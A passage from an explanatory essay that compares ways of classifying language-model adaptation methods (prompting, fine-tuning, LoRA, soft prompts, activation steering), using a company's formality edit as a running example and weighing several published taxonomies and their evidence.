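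The argument for classing steering as adaptation requires only that some steering methods reliably change some behaviours, and the evidence supports that. It doesn't show that steering methods are reliable in general. Prompting also fails on some behaviours and still counts as adaptation, so steering's failures don't disqualify it.

The claim about place is also true, but only as a description of the software. Adding a constant vector at every token is equivalent to adding a bias, so the simplest kind of steering is distinct only in how the company applies it.

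### The eight criteria

Ostermann and colleagues took their criteria from earlier surveys and datasets, which usually covered only a few of them at a time.

| Criterion | Meaning | Question for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Stable results over repeated trials and varied inputs within one domain | Does nearly every reply become more formal? |
| Generalisation | The change carries over to settings absent from training | Does it work for messages about insurance as well as parcels? |
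| Specificity | The change is precise and has few side effects | Are the answers still correct and complete? |
| Compute efficiency | Low cost in training, memory and running time | How much hardware does it need? |
| Data efficiency | Good results from few or noisy examples | How many formal replies must staff write? |
| Composability | Several adaptations work together without harmful interactions | Can the replies also become more polite? |
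| Usability | A clear procedure, suitable tools and transparent behaviour | Can the existing staff set it up and check it? |
| Reversibility | Someone can undo or adjust it without lasting effects | Can the old tone return tomorrow? |

Ratings of reliability and generalisation depend on how the company defines the domain. If a vector works on parcels but fails on insurance, it is reliable but generalises badly when the domain is "parcels", and it is unreliable when the domain is "customer service". Two evaluators who define the domain differently could therefore give different ratings even if they agree on every reply.

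The preprint gives the following ratings. A plus means published work commonly demonstrates the property under standard settings, and a minus means published work regularly reports a limitation or drawback. A zero can mean mixed evidence, too little research or strong dependence on the task.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Specificity | Compute | Data | Composability | Usability | Reversibility |
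|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting and in-context learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + | + | + | + |
| Full fine-tuning and RLHF | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| Adapters | + | + | 0 | + | − | + | − | + |
| Soft prompts | + | + | 0 | + | 0 | + | − | + |
| LoRA | + | + | 0 | + | 0 | + | − | + |
| Difference-based steering | + | 0 | + | + | + | 0 | 0 | + |
| Optimisation-based steering | + | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |
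| Dictionary-based steering | 0 | + | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | + |

Difference-based steering covers vectors that people compute by subtraction, optimisation-based steering covers trained edits such as ReFT, and dictionary-based steering uses SAE features.

### How distinct steering is in the ratings

Specificity is the only criterion on which steering has a plus and no other family (prompting, PEFT or full fine-tuning) does. Most of the case that steering achieves something distinct therefore depends on that column.

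The three kinds of steering also differ a good deal. If we count one step for a difference between a zero and a plus or minus, and two steps for a difference between a plus and a minus, difference-based steering is four steps from prompting, five from LoRA and six from dictionary-based steering. Optimisation-based steering lies between the other two kinds, three steps from each. This count treats all criteria as equally important, which they rarely are, but it still shows that a company interested only in results would not obviously sort these methods by whether they edit activations.

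LoRA and soft prompts have identical ratings, although LoRA changes weight matrices throughout the model and soft prompts add vectors in front of the input. Ostermann and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings leave out differences in performance and implementation, so methods with similar ratings may still differ substantially in accuracy and in where they are useful. The ratings therefore can't help a company choose between LoRA and a soft prompt.

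The zeros also differ in how much evidence supports them. Prompting gets a zero for reliability because many tests have shown that results change with the wording, while optimisation-based steering gets a zero for composability because hardly anyone has tested it. The company should therefore treat prompting's unreliability as a known risk and the composability of steering as an open question.

The table has no column for interpretability, even though Ostermann and colleagues list it among the benefits of treating steering as adaptation. Usability combines transparency with tools and ease of use, so a single symbol can't show that a method is easy to understand but hard to set up. The criteria also leave out whether a method works on closed models, which determines the choice for many companies.

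### The evidence behind the ratings

Functional criteria should reflect what a method achieves, but some of the specificity ratings reflect how the method works. Difference-based steering gets a plus partly because its measured drop on MMLU was 2% to 4%. Optimisation-based steering gets a plus because ReFT edits chosen layers and positions, and dictionary-based steering gets one mainly because SAEs have separate features that people can change one at a time. LoRA gets a zero because it spreads its matrices through the model and adapts whole tasks. None of these facts about mechanism shows how many unrelated behaviours change.

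Steering has no clear lead in direct measurements. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a well-written instruction reduced relevance and fluency less than any steering method that changed the replies as strongly. Even a vector that passes the usual tests may have a serious side effect. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) tested steering methods meant to make models refuse fewer harmless requests. All the methods achieved this without harming general abilities, and the models still refused openly harmful requests. But the steered models became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. A plus for specificity therefore depends on which side effects researchers have tested for.

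Ostermann and colleagues rate compute efficiency inconsistently. They give optimisation-based steering a zero because its training takes about as much compute as PEFT, but they give adapters, soft prompts and LoRA, which are all PEFT methods, a plus. If methods that need equal compute got equal ratings, optimisation-based steering would be one step closer to LoRA.

The composability ratings have a similar problem. The paper cites work on task arithmetic as evidence that people can combine steering vectors. But task arithmetic combines changes to weights, so it's odd to count it in favor of steering when full fine-tuning gets a minus on the same criterion. LoRA gets a plus because other work has combined several LoRAs without further training, but the main text says combining them cleanly remains difficult, so a zero would fit the text better.

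Full fine-tuning gets a plus for generalisation because modern chat models, which developers train on large and varied data, have broad abilities. This is weak evidence that a model would generalise well after a company fine-tunes it on 2,000 replies about parcels.

Ostermann and colleagues call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive". They describe the paper as a conceptual argument that draws on published results, and ask for shared benchmarks to test all the methods together. These caveats answer complaints about individual ratings, since few readers expect a position paper to settle them. They are a weaker defense of the claim that steering is distinct, because that claim depends on one column, and much of the evidence for that column is about mechanism.

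They also reply to the objection that the question is only about terminology. They say that treating steering as adaptation gives developers another place to intervene, and makes them consider steering when they would otherwise only fine-tune or prompt. That benefit doesn't depend on the ratings. But some of the advantages they list apply only to certain kinds of steering. For example, they say that steering needs no gradient computation, which is true of a difference in means but not of ReFT.

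### Their advice on choosing a method

Ostermann and colleagues base their advice on how widely a change should apply and how long it should last:

| Need | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| A lasting change that should hold across most inputs | Full fine-tuning or RLHF |
| A modular change for one task | PEFT |
| A quick or exploratory change without training | Prompting |
| A temporary or conditional change that leaves the original model intact | Steering |

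The company wants every reply to be formal from now on, so this advice points towards training. But an instruction also lasts as long as it stays in the prompt, and prompting handles general traits such as formality well. If the company wanted formality only in replies to complaints, the advice would point towards steering, although the company could also switch on a LoRA for those requests. The advice describes how people usually use each method more than what the method can do.

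The company would do better to ask first which methods its model allows, and then which of them produces good replies. An instruction is the natural method to try first because it needs no training and is easy to remove. If the instruction is too weak, or customers can get the model to ignore it, the company can compute a vector from a modest set of contrasting examples. Training a LoRA or an activation edit makes sense if the vector also falls short and the company has enough good replies to train on. The company can then choose how to store and apply the change based on how long it should last.

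### Three tests from model editing

Researchers who edit single facts in a trained model commonly judge an edit by its reliability, generality and locality. Suppose the company shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 and edits the model to match. Reliability measures whether the model now answers "14 days" to the question used for the edit. Generality measures whether it gives the same answer to other wordings of the question, such as "How long do I have to send this back?" Locality measures whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. If 97 of 100 such answers are unchanged, the locality is 97%.

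All three are properties of behaviour, so an editor can measure them without knowing whether the change is in the weights, the activations or the prompt. This makes them more consistently functional than the eight criteria. Reliability here means that the edit succeeded on its own question, while Ostermann and colleagues use the word for stable results across many inputs. Locality is close to their specificity and does not refer to the number of layers the edit changes.

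The tests work for a fact because some questions are unrelated to it. A question about delivery times has nothing to do with returns, so its answer shouldn't change. But if the company wants every reply to be formal, every answer should change in tone while its content stays the same. Comparing whole answers would count each success as a failure of locality, so the company would have to compare particular properties of each reply, such as its accuracy and length. The three tests also leave out cost, data and reversibility, so they can't replace the longer list.

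### Six dimensions for keeping records

Afdideh and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for people who have to document changes to AI systems. They classify 48 techniques on six dimensions: mechanism, goal, the data required, how long the technique persists, how much of the model's structure it affects, and the type of model. The type of model rules out some techniques. For example, prompting can't be used on a model that doesn't take text as input.

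Afdideh and colleagues give a legal reason for wanting such detail. Under the EU AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model may take on some of the provider's obligations. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models set the threshold at one third of the computation used in the original training. Afdideh and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg's objection that this threshold can miss steering, which may change a model's behaviour substantially with almost no computation.

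| Technique | Mechanism | Persistence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Context injection | One session, or the life of a stored version | Input and output |
| LoRA | Parameter update | Permanent | Part of the model, or a separate module |
| ReFT | Parameter update | Permanent | A separate module |
| Activation steering | Activation manipulation | Transient | Activations |

Whether ReFT counts as steering depends on how a taxonomy defines its categories. Ostermann and colleagues count it as steering, but Afdideh and colleagues class it as a parameter update because it trains parameters. Their mechanism dimension therefore mixes what is trained with what changes while the model runs.

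Persistence is ambiguous for steering too, because the addition disappears after each run but the file that holds the vector may stay in use for years. Afdideh and colleagues account for this by listing stored steering vectors among artefacts that persist from version to version. They recommend recording the persistence of the model's parameters separately from that of the whole system. An auditor can use the scheme to find out what the company changed and for how long, but it has no entry for how well the change worked or which side effects it had.

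### Potentiality and actuality

Gröger and colleagues classify changes by what each change requires of the original model, using two terms from Aristotle. An ability is in potentiality if the model gained it in pretraining but doesn't yet use it. Adaptation actualises the ability by bringing it into use.

To study this, they subtract the original model's activation from the adapted model's for each input x. They split the result into its average over all inputs and a remainder:

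F(x) = F̄ + F̃(x)

The average F̄ is a constant vector, and the remainder F̃(x) varies with the input. Suppose adaptation shifts one message by (2, 0.5, 0) and another by (2, −0.5, 0). The average shift is (2, 0, 0). Its squared length is 4, and the squared length of each full shift is 4.25, so the constant part accounts for 4/4.25, or about 94%, of the squared length.

In their experiments with rank-8 LoRAs, the constant part made up 83% of the shift on 17 tasks with labelled answers and 71% on the nine behaviours. Replacing each LoRA's output with its average kept 85% of the gain on the tasks and 86% on the behaviours. With full fine-tuning, the constant part made up 81% of the shift on the tasks. In-context learning relied more on changes that vary with the input, and its average shift was almost at right angles to LoRA's.

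They then trained a shift adapter, their term for a constant vector at every layer, from scratch. Its accuracy on the 17 tasks was 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA, 71.8% for full fine-tuning and 62.0% for the original models. But constant vectors did worse than full fine-tuning in Adila and colleagues' experiments. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since most tasks in the newer study only require the model to choose an answer or a category.

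Gröger and colleagues propose a test based on this. If a constant vector can produce the behaviour on inputs not seen in training, adaptation has actualised an ability. If the gain appears only on training items, the model has memorised them.

The same method can have different effects depending on the model. Gröger and colleagues adapted OLMo 2 7B at several points during its pretraining to write in 42 scripts, such as Thai. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA produced 40 to 42 of the scripts and the constant vectors only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the constant vectors produced 38 to 41. So LoRA supplied something the model lacked at the early stage, while a constant vector was enough later. Labels such as "LoRA" and "steering" don't distinguish between these two cases.

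The constant part of a LoRA is sufficient for most of the gain on the tasks, but often it isn't necessary. Removing it left 61% of the gain, and two other ways of removing it left 75% and 84%. A constant vector can also carry new information, so success with one alone doesn't prove that the model had all the knowledge beforehand. The shift adapters learned an arbitrary cipher for the first letter of the input, which pretraining could not have taught, about as well as LoRA did. Gröger and colleagues explain that training supplied the table of letters and the model already knew how to use a table.

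### Three hard cases

A good taxonomy should sensibly classify changes that fall between the usual families, such as a formality vector that the company has folded into a bias, a LoRA that it switches on only for some requests, and a soft prompt.

| Case | Ostermann and colleagues | Model-editing tests | Afdideh and colleagues | Gröger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector folded into a bias | Steering before, a weight change after | Same scores before and after | Mechanism, persistence and scope change | A constant shift before and after |
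| LoRA switched per request | PEFT | Depends on the LoRA and the switch | A parameter update in a separate module | Depends on how much of its shift is constant |
| Soft prompt | PEFT, with the same ratings as LoRA | Depends on the soft prompt | A parameter update to part of the model | Unknown until someone measures its shift |

Folding the vector into a bias changes no reply, but it turns the company's edit from steering into a weight change. If we then class the edit with full fine-tuning, its specificity rating drops from a plus to a minus, though a functional criterion shouldn't change when the function stays the same. Its reversibility rating may reasonably change, because the company now has to restore a weight to undo the edit. The model-editing tests handle this case best because they give identical replies identical scores, but they can't show that the edit has become harder to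 switch off.

Afdideh and colleagues would record the fold as a new mechanism, a permanent change and a different scope, which suits an auditor. If the model has no bias where the fold must go, adding one could also count as a change of architecture. None of the 18 models that Gröger and colleagues tested has a bias at the end of its MLPs, where the fold would have to go. Only five have any biases, all inside attention.

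Gröger and colleagues prove that, in the usual design, no change to a layer's attention parameters, including the biases, adds the same nonzero vector b to the layer's output for every input. Changing the value biases does add a constant to attention's output, but the MLP in the same layer then reads the altered stream, and its output changes differently for each input. To prove the result, they suppose that such a change exists and multiply the incoming activations by a larger and larger number. Because the model rescales activations before attention, attention's output stays the same and becomes negligible next to the growing stream that the MLP reads. The effect of the parameter change on the MLP's output therefore shrinks to zero, so the change must add exactly b to attention's output. The MLP must then give the same output with and without b added to its input, whatever that input is.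 Since the MLP's output also doesn't depend on the overall scale of its input, it would have to be the same for all inputs, which contradicts the assumption that it varies.

A LoRA that is switched on or off for each request is hard to classify because of the switch. Ostermann and colleagues class it as PEFT, but it is conditional and temporary, and they give those two properties as reasons for choosing steering. Afdideh and colleagues list LoRA as a permanent update, but also list swappable LoRAs as separate modules. The company could record that its file is permanent and each use is temporary. The model-editing tests would need to cover the switch as well as the LoRA. If the LoRA damages 4% of answers to unrelated requests when it is on, and the switch turns it on for a quarter of those requests, customers see damage in about 1% of all answers to unrelated requests, provided that quarter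 is typical of the rest.

The model processes soft and written prompts in the same way, but both Ostermann and colleagues and Afdideh and colleagues separate them because soft prompts come from training and written prompts come from a person. This confuses how someone makes a change with where it acts. The distinction is more useful for estimating the resources a method needs than for predicting behaviour. Gröger and colleagues did not test soft prompts. Their results for in-context learning suggest that the shift a soft prompt causes may vary a good deal with the input, but a trained prefix could behave differently.

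### Separating the place from the results

Most of these difficulties arise because one label has to describe both where a change acts and how well it performs. A two-part scheme would describe these separately. None of the papers above proposes this scheme, and nobody has tested it.

One part of the taxonomy would record where the change is made (the input text, the input vectors, the weights, the activations or the output scores) and which tokens and requests it affects. The other would record measured properties, such as the gain in the target behaviour, the side effects, the resources required and the steps needed to undo the change. Two changes that produce the same outputs for every input must have the same behavioural scores, wherever they act, but they may differ in the resources they require and how easily they can be undone.

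For Llama 3.1 8B, the company's record could look like this:

| Change | Place | Behaviour | Cost and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality vector | Activations after layer 15, at every token | Measure it | 8 KB; can differ for each request |
| The same vector as a bias | Weights of layer 15 | Same as the row above | 8 KB more in the model file; affects every request |
| Rank-8 LoRA, switched per request | Weights, for chosen requests | Measure the LoRA and the switch | 42 MB; can differ for each request |
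| Soft prompt of 20 vectors | Input vectors | Measure it | 164 KB; takes up room in the context |

In this record, the company would enter "activations, at selected tokens" as the place for LoReFT and then test the replies. It wouldn't have to decide whether LoReFT is steering or PEFT. The company could also note beside the place whether someone wrote, computed or trained the change, since that affects how much work it takes to make another one.

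The scheme would also let researchers test the claim that steering is distinct. They could check whether changes in the same place have similar results, and whether activation edits have fewer side effects than weight changes of equal strength. There is already reason to doubt that place alone predicts much, because in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, a trained vector did far better than a difference in means, although both were constant vectors in the same place.

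The drawback is that the simple table of pluses and minuses disappears. Specificity would be rated for one vector, at one strength, in one model, for one behaviour, rather than for steering in general. A fair comparison would also need the same tests for every method, which is the first thing Ostermann and colleagues ask the field to build. Until those tests exist, many entries under "Behaviour" would stay empty unless the company filled them in by reading its own model's replies.
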